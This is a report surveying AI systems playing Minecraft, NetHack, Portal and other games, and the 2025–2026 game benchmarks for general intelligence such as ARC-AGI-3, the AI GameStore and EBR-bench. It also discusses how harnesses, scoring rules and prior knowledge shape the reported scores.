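In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours with ordinary computer controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any earlier AI system in the test but did not finish the game. An exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest where Astra had stored its most valuable equipment and the bed where it would reappear after dying, and Astra later spent several hours farming potatoes.

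Simpler explanations fit the behaviour at least as well as the "distinctly human lapse in motivation" that Tom's Hardware described. A player who has lost everything needs food, and a language model can lose track of the larger goal during a very long task.

The two runs used different models and different numbers of players as well as different interfaces, and luck played a part in both, so the interface alone may not explain the difference between them. The Gemini team, for example, nearly lost all its Eyes of Ender at once.

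The comparison fits the SIMA Team's finding that earlier Gemini models did badly with a keyboard and mouse until they had trained on gameplay, though they could presumably have explained how to do many of the tasks. A model that writes a program can use what it has learned from text and leave the aiming and walking to other software.

### NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987, shows its world as text characters, so a model doesn't need to interpret pictures, but the game is still extremely hard. To win, or "ascend", the player has to reach the bottom of a dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the top, and then cross several further worlds to offer it at an altar. The dungeon is different in every game. A dead character cannot come back, so a policy that dies once every 11 minutes can't realistically win.

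Heinrich Küttler and colleagues at Facebook released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020. They wanted a game with Minecraft's depth that ran fast enough for reinforcement learning on ordinary hardware. At each step the agent receives the map as a grid of symbols, the latest message, the character's condition and the inventory, and sends back a key press. In a 2021 competition at the NeurIPS conference, no entry came close to completing the game. The best entries relied on hand-written rules, and the winner's median score was about three times that of the best neural network.

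Language models did not do better at first. In BALROG, a 2024 set of games for testing them, the best model made less than 2% of the possible progress in NetHack.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026. Kenny found no earlier win by a language model. Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, and had come fairly close on its first. In January, Kenny had thought that success would need a carefully handmade harness. Astra wrote its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave the model the terminal screen with some added structure, let it send several actions together, automated tedious tasks and kept notes in files.

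The run was open-book, with documentation and the game's source code available. This is less of an advantage over people than it sounds, because reading the source is "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). Kenny also argues that a model can explain a NetHack rule well and then fail to apply it in play. So access to the rules doesn't by itself explain the win, although earlier models might also have done better with the source code and a harness of their own.

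Ryan and colleagues are less impressed, saying that the wins by hand-written bots and by Astra were narrow and depended on lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. Astra did play a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. It won one of its three attempts and came close in another, which is too few attempts to estimate a success rate but doesn't look like pure luck.

Their own company, Antithesis, sells software that finds faults in other programs by exploring what they can do. With help from AI agents, they used it to find a winning course of play within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons. This differs from Astra's achievement because a search can try many courses of play in the same dungeon and keep one that wins, while Astra had to survive each decision as it came. Still, the result shows that a program can master one of the hardest games ever made without being a general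 agent.

### Portal

Portal, a 2007 puzzle game, is closer to the first-person worlds DeepMind had used. The player makes pairs of linked openings in walls and floors and must work out how to use them to reach an exit. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the whole game in early September 2026.

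The harness paused the game while the model generated its response. Astra received screenshots and the player's position, then sent a sequence of inputs, and the game ran just long enough to carry them out. The run took 3,336 requests to the harness and would have cost $571 at list prices. Notebookcheck called the pauses a clever workaround for the gap between the model's speed and the game's. Pausing is fair, since DeepMind Lab had also paused for its agents, but with unlimited time for every jump, the run tested spatial reasoning and planning much more than reactions.

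CozyBlaze did not present the run as a benchmark. When announcing it, CozyBlaze recalled that one of OpenAI's technical goals in 2016 was to solve a wide variety of games with a single agent. OpenAI had wanted Universe to lead to such an agent. Ten years later, one OpenAI model had finished Portal and won NetHack without separate training for either run.

### What the wins measure

| Run | Interface | Result |
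|---|---|---|
| Voyager, Minecraft | Text description of the game; programs using ready-made functions | Diamond tools in one run out of three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Screenshots and a text map; buttons | Finished in 813 hours, then in about 406 |
| Gemini 4 Argon team, Minecraft | Text description of the game; programs it wrote itself | Killed the dragon in 27 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Minecraft | Ordinary computer controls | Unfinished after 141 hours |
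| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | Terminal text; keys and helper programs | Won on the third attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra, Portal | Screenshots and position; inputs while the game is paused | Finished in about 24 hours |

A win by one of these systems could be due to the model, the harness, the interface or knowledge of the game from training text. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same, which they did in few of the game runs.

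The best evidence that the harness affects performance comes from outside these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Pokémon results are evidence that the model also affects performance, since GPT-5 finished in about a third of the steps that o3 needed.

By late 2026 the line between model and harness had also blurred. People wrote Voyager's prompts and basic functions, but Astra wrote its own NetHack harness, and the Gemini team wrote its own tools. One of these tools, a fix for a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, appears in 655 of the team's programs. When a model writes its own harness, much of the credit for it belongs to the model. But people still supplied some parts, such as Mineflayer's perfect view of nearby blocks and the tool that paused Portal.

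Prior knowledge is the hardest to separate out, because all of these games are old and have been written about extensively. Gemini's search for tea shows how closely a model may follow what it has read. Under François Chollet's measure of intelligence, that reading would count as prior knowledge or experience, and these wins would earn much less credit than their difficulty suggests. But reading cannot have supplied everything. No guide covered the Gemini team's randomly generated world, and the players had to get themselves out of many unexpected situations, including some they had caused.

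GPT-6 Astra played NetHack and Portal, and developers use the same model for programming and office work. Earlier agents lacked this kind of generality. DQN needed a new network for each Atari game, and even Dreamer 4 could do only tasks that lead to getting a diamond in Minecraft.

### Were games a detour?

None of these models learned its game by playing it repeatedly for reward, the way DeepMind had expected general agents to learn. Most of their breadth came from text. This supports Andrej Karpathy's view that the emphasis on reinforcement learning in games was a misstep. Years of work on Minecraft produced agents that could do little more than find diamonds, whereas a model not built for Minecraft later killed the dragon.

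The language models also count against DeepMind's 2016 argument that general intelligence might depend on rich physical surroundings. They acquired broad abilities mainly from text and code. Some, including Gemini, also trained on images and video, but none acquired those abilities in a world where it had to move and act. The SIMA 2 results suggested that the argument is stronger for physical control.

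David Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", argue the opposite in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that a model that imitates people cannot get far beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out. They conclude that agents will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. The agents' rewards could come from measurements in the world, such as a person's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than people's opinions of their answers.

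Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton accept that the game agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that language models gained far more breadth. They don't claim that the game agents had been on course for general intelligence, but they think the switch to human data gave up an agent's valuable ability to discover knowledge for itself.

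The strongest support for this side comes from the history of the methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, trained agents on a reward that a network had learned from people's choices between short clips of the agents' behavior. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. In 2022, OpenAI used the same idea to train its language models to follow instructions. For the reinforcement learning, it used PPO, the algorithm it had used to train its Sonic and Dota 2 agents.

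Reinforcement learning then became central to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using a variant of PPO to train a model on problems whose answers software could check. During this training, which used no examples of human reasoning, the model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such problems work much like games with a score, because the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

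This doesn't prove that the work on games was necessary. Reinforcement learning is older than the Atari experiments, and researchers might have developed the same algorithms on simulated robots. DeepSeek's model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to a contest problem, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. OpenAI's Universe agents had failed at many browser tasks for the same reason.

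AlphaGo had avoided this problem in 2016 by learning from human games before it practised for reward, and OpenAI's Minecraft agent did the same with video. Modern reasoning models follow that order on a much larger scale. If there was a detour, it was the hope that reward in a rich enough world could also supply breadth. The methods for improving an agent that already had some ability remained useful.

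The companies' own accounts don't show how much each ingredient contributed. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't indicate their shares. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, write that games have driven some of DeepMind's biggest breakthroughs, from Atari to protein structure. They made this claim while announcing new partnerships with game developers, and the protein example fits it only loosely, because AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures and not from reward.

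Some researchers use games for a more modest purpose. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, values them as "microcosms", small and measurable worlds that contain some of the difficulties of the real one. Craftax is a fast, simplified game with elements of Minecraft and NetHack. Cornelisse trained a small network on it from scratch with PPO, and after 20 billion steps the network earned 71% of the maximum reward. The network is not general, but it had no text to draw on, so it learned everything it could do in the game by playing. That makes learning from experience easier to study in this network than in GPT-6 Astra.

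## Games built to measure general intelligence, 2025 to 2026

Language models are trained on much of what people have written about Pokémon, Minecraft and NetHack. To find out how well a model plays without that help, researchers need games that cannot have appeared in its training data, and human players who are new to them too. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of 135 such games. The foundation keeps 110 of them private.

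### Games without instructions

The two earlier ARC tests consisted of coloured-grid puzzles, and developers seem to have trained models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3. Models receive each puzzle as a grid of numbers that stand for colours, and while solving one, Gemini 3 wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses this code, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection if a model has been trained on a huge number of similar ones.

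Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work in different ways.

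The designers of ARC-AGI-3 left out numbers, letters and pictures of familiar things such as keys and flowers. They still assumed that players have some basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people depend on familiar cues, and ARC-AGI-3 removes many of the same cues for both people and models.

The designers also checked whether any two games were too similar. A pair failed if one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. Two games with separate solutions of 400 and 600 lines, for example, would fail if a 450-line program solved both.

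Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all.

### Scoring by actions

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

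The human figure comes from the middle performer among the people who completed the level. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%. An agent can earn some extra credit for beating the human figure, but the formula ignores any advantage beyond 15%. Later levels count for more. In a made-up game with five levels, the calculation might look like this:

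| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted total is 403. Dividing it by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a score of about 27%. This agent completed four of the five levels and never needed more than twice as many actions as people. It could not have scored above 10/15, or 67%, without completing the last level, however efficient it was.

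The typical person also scores well below 100%, because many people fail to complete the later levels. OpenAI estimated from the human game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The score covers only what happens inside the game, not how long a model thinks before each move or what the computing costs. It also leaves out how much relevant training the model has had, which Chollet's 2019 definition includes. A high score therefore shows that a system learns new games efficiently, but the system may have needed enormous resources to develop that ability.

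### Low scores and lost memory

All four leading models scored below 1% on a set of 55 private games at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%.

The foundation gave the models no special harness, only a short general instruction to win the game, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. Its own trials supported this decision. On one public game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the other public games. On another public game, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

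But the plain setup could itself affect how a model played. OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the private games, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its engineers found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. In a long game, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

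OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model nearly tripled its score on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that has a model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. The model's network stays the same.

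| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC's original software | 13.3% |
| With reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| With a harness that writes each game as a program | 95.4% |

The last figure is a little high, because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games while designing a harness. Still, one model's scores ranged from 13.3% to 95.4%, so it is hard to treat any single figure as the model's ability.

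### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The other, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and up to 99.9% with the adapter.

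Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure almost certainly comes from the adapter runs, since a model that efficient should average more than 62.7%.

The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 (about $340 a game) compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. In the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090.

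TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. A model on that setting presumably has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from a fuller record of the game, which helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

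Which score is fairer depends on its use. The standard harness is useful for measuring progress between models because it gives them all the same conditions. TNW pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% without the adapter and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in a few months.

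The adapter gives a better idea of what a working system can do. A person who had to forget every thought after each move and rely on notes would also play badly. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, and any developer can use the same features, so the foundation's original objection to hand-made harnesses mostly doesn't apply. But the 99.9% measures the model together with its memory software.

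OpenAI presented the result as a sign that AGI had arrived. According to TNW, ARC Prize, which organises the test, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the test's 55 small turn-based games cover very few of those skills. It sees each version of ARC as a measure of one remaining gap between machines and people, so a high score shows that one gap has closed. On this view, failing the test is good evidence against AGI, but passing it is much weaker evidence in favour.

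By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions. The adapter nearly eliminated the score difference between the OpenAI and Google models, so the standard score partly reflects how well a model performs after losing its memory.

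The foundation also ran a competition for systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, with tight limits on computing power. The company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) described its entry for an earlier round, which used a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem and wrote Python code to explore it. The competition used another set of private games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. But if a small, single-purpose system can score over 70% on games it has never seen, a score that high does not require general intelligence.

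### The AI GameStore

ARC-AGI-3's games are narrow by design, with no language, no culture and no need for quick reactions. In February 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues proposed almost the opposite in *AI GAMESTORE*. They argued that the best test of human-like general intelligence is how well a system learns to play all the games that people make and enjoy, compared with people given the same amount of play. They call these games the "Multiverse of Human Games". Two of them, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, had worked with Lake on the Frostbite comparison ten years earlier.

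They argue that people invent games as small versions of real activities, and that games survive because they exercise abilities people need. Chess involves planning, role-playing games involve dealing with others, and sports involve physical skill. To learn any game as fast as a person does, a system would need nearly the full range of human abilities.

The proposal also addresses a problem with Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives the most weight to environments that a short program can describe. Most of those are games that nobody would want to play. Ying and colleagues would instead weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. This openly ties the measure to human interests and avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference machine. But researchers would have to choose how to approximate the distribution of games that people might create, since nobody knows the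 true one.

Testing models on real commercial games would raise problems with copyright, incompatible software and slow model responses, so the group rebuilt them:

1. They collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries, plus 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a program could score and a person could play within minutes.
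2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game from a description.
3. Automated tests found bugs, and the model fixed them.
4. A person played the game and asked for changes, usually four or five times.

The first set has 100 games, and each took about half an hour to make. In a separate study, people judged the copies to be far more similar to their originals than to other games. Ying and colleagues published 10% of the games and kept the rest for testing.

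They then compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. For the models, the game paused after every second while the model chose its next actions and updated its notes. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median. Many models took at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so very low scores reduce it sharply. The models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and mostly scored 10–30% of the human median in the others. The group counted every score below 1% as 1%. Under that rule, a model that scored 25% on 65 games and zero on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.1%, although its ordinary mean would be nearly 17%. With a minimum of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to 3.6%. The models were clearly much worse than people,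 but the size of the gap depends partly on the minimum chosen.

The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. They did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to explain this.

The sample is far from representative of all human games, because it consists of casual games with keyboard controls and excludes any that need a long session or much specialist knowledge. Two minutes is also little time to learn a game. One of the tested models came from the same company as the model that wrote the games, which might have given it some advantage, although it did no better than its main rivals. The tested models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also several generations old, so their failures are little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

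### Learning from repeated play

The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve when they play the same game repeatedly, as a person usually gets better at a new job over weeks. ARC-AGI-3 and the first GameStore experiment do not test this because each covers only a player's first encounter with a game.

It uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test takes people two to four hours to play. A model plays it 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook and a list of cards, and can keep notes between attempts. Only the last fifth of the attempts count, so the model can experiment in earlier ones without lowering its score.

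In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that models learned almost nothing over thirty attempts. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that throughout, though they probably started better than many beginners.

The models' main weakness was controlling "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, random play lost 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The expert's days therefore lasted about 15 rounds and the models' about eight.

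Models also explored too little. The choice of starting deck can double the best possible score, and there are at least 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. A written strategy guide raised the models' scores by only two to three and a half objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

These conclusions were soon out of date. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. This was good play and within the rules, but a score that depends on one card gives little information about how well a model plays the rest of the game, so Epoch AI banned the card.

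Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that by early December, three models had improved substantially over ten attempts: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. This is important evidence that language models can use more than what they learned in training. Their networks do not change between attempts, so they can carry over what they learn only through their notes, much as AdA had to rely on its memory within an episode.

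Epoch AI's SpireClimb uses a better-known game, Slay the Spire, and its sequel. The player climbs a tower of randomly arranged fights, adds cards to a deck and starts again after dying. Models that could barely win a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The sequel came out in 2026, after some models' training data ended, so it is harder to prepare for. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in the sequel anyway, though the model could have learned a lot from text about the first game.

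### How DeepMind defines and measures AGI now

Google DeepMind no longer treats success in games as its main measure of progress towards AGI. In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and others at the company published *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems by how well they perform and how many tasks they can do.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example from 2023 | General example from 2023 |
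|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

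Morris and colleagues count a system as general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need a body. They place DeepMind's most famous game programs near the highest level for narrow systems, so by this standard the programs' scores were never evidence of generality. They also wanted tests based on tasks that people value in real life, though they did not supply one. This preference counts against using abstract games as the main evidence.

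A system that can do most cognitive work could rate highly under *Levels of AGI* even if its training was extremely inefficient, whereas ARC Prize's definition depends on how efficiently a system acquires each skill.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed framework of ten cognitive abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would test a system on held-out tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls in the human range. Each ability is reported separately, so poor learning is visible even when reasoning is excellent. The company offered prizes for new tests of the abilities that existing tests covered worst.

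In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. The first tournament was in chess, played without the help of chess programs. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. A model lost a game if it repeatedly failed to suggest a legal move, and one of the weaker entrants lost every game of its match this way.

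In February 2026 they added poker, in which players act without knowing their opponents' cards, and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk, form alliances and try to identify hidden enemies. An opponent can always get stronger, so such contests have no maximum score. But the rankings compare models only with one another, and all three games are thoroughly documented, so the contests are better suited to comparing particular skills than to deciding whether a system is generally intelligent.

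At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He put the chance of reaching it by the end of the decade at about 50%, and said the ability to come up with new questions and theories was among the abilities still missing. He has long used Go to illustrate this. AlphaGo found moves that surprised experts, but he would expect an AGI to be able to invent a game as good as Go. ARC Prize is moving in a similar direction and, according to Faisal, plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

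### Do game scores predict other abilities?

Luo and colleagues point out that good results in one game, even on held-out levels, do not guarantee success in another, because a different game can change what the actions do and what the goal is. ARC-AGI-3 addresses this by making every game new, but predicting performance outside games still requires a further inference.

Evidence for that step is hard to collect because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will appear related. A game score is useful if it predicts something that a model's other scores do not. Researchers would get more convincing evidence from an experiment in which they improved a model's play and then checked whether it had also become better at unrelated work.

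ARC Prize's best argument for its tests comes from the first one, a set of puzzles from 2019. Language models did badly on these puzzles for years, even as the models grew larger and improved on other tests. Scores jumped in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and agents that could do useful programming followed in 2025. The foundation takes this as a sign that its puzzles detected an important new ability early. This is only one episode, interpreted afterwards, and the puzzles were not games, but a predictive test should produce this kind of pattern.

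The 2026 results are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but solved a famous mathematical problem, so the score was a poor guide to its mathematical ability. The low score was partly due to missing memory, but even with better settings, the model scored below the estimated human average on the public games.

Astra's large gain in unfamiliar games did not bring a similar gain in its overall abilities. Under the standard harness, it scored eight times as high as Sol on the games. But according to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same as the model it replaced. Its score on long knowledge-work tasks rose by about 80 Elo points, enough to win roughly 61% of comparisons with the older model, but its score on another test, based on economically valuable work, fell by about as much. Artificial Analysis replaced the index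 with a harder version the next day, so the old one may have missed some improvements.

Top scores also do not guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter.

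Training models on games has had mixed effects on their other abilities. In 2025 Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a small model that handles text and images on simple games such as Snake, and it improved on visual mathematics problems it had not practised. SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics, science and coding as it learned to play. This may be because Xie's model practised reasoning about each move, while SIMA 2 mostly learned to control a character.

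Epoch AI calls learning a board game a reasonable proxy for learning on the job, but its results so far do not test that link. Some models now improve at the game with practice and others don't, so researchers could test the link directly. They could give both groups an unfamiliar job to repeat ten times, with the same opportunity to take notes, and see whether the models that learned the game also learn the job.
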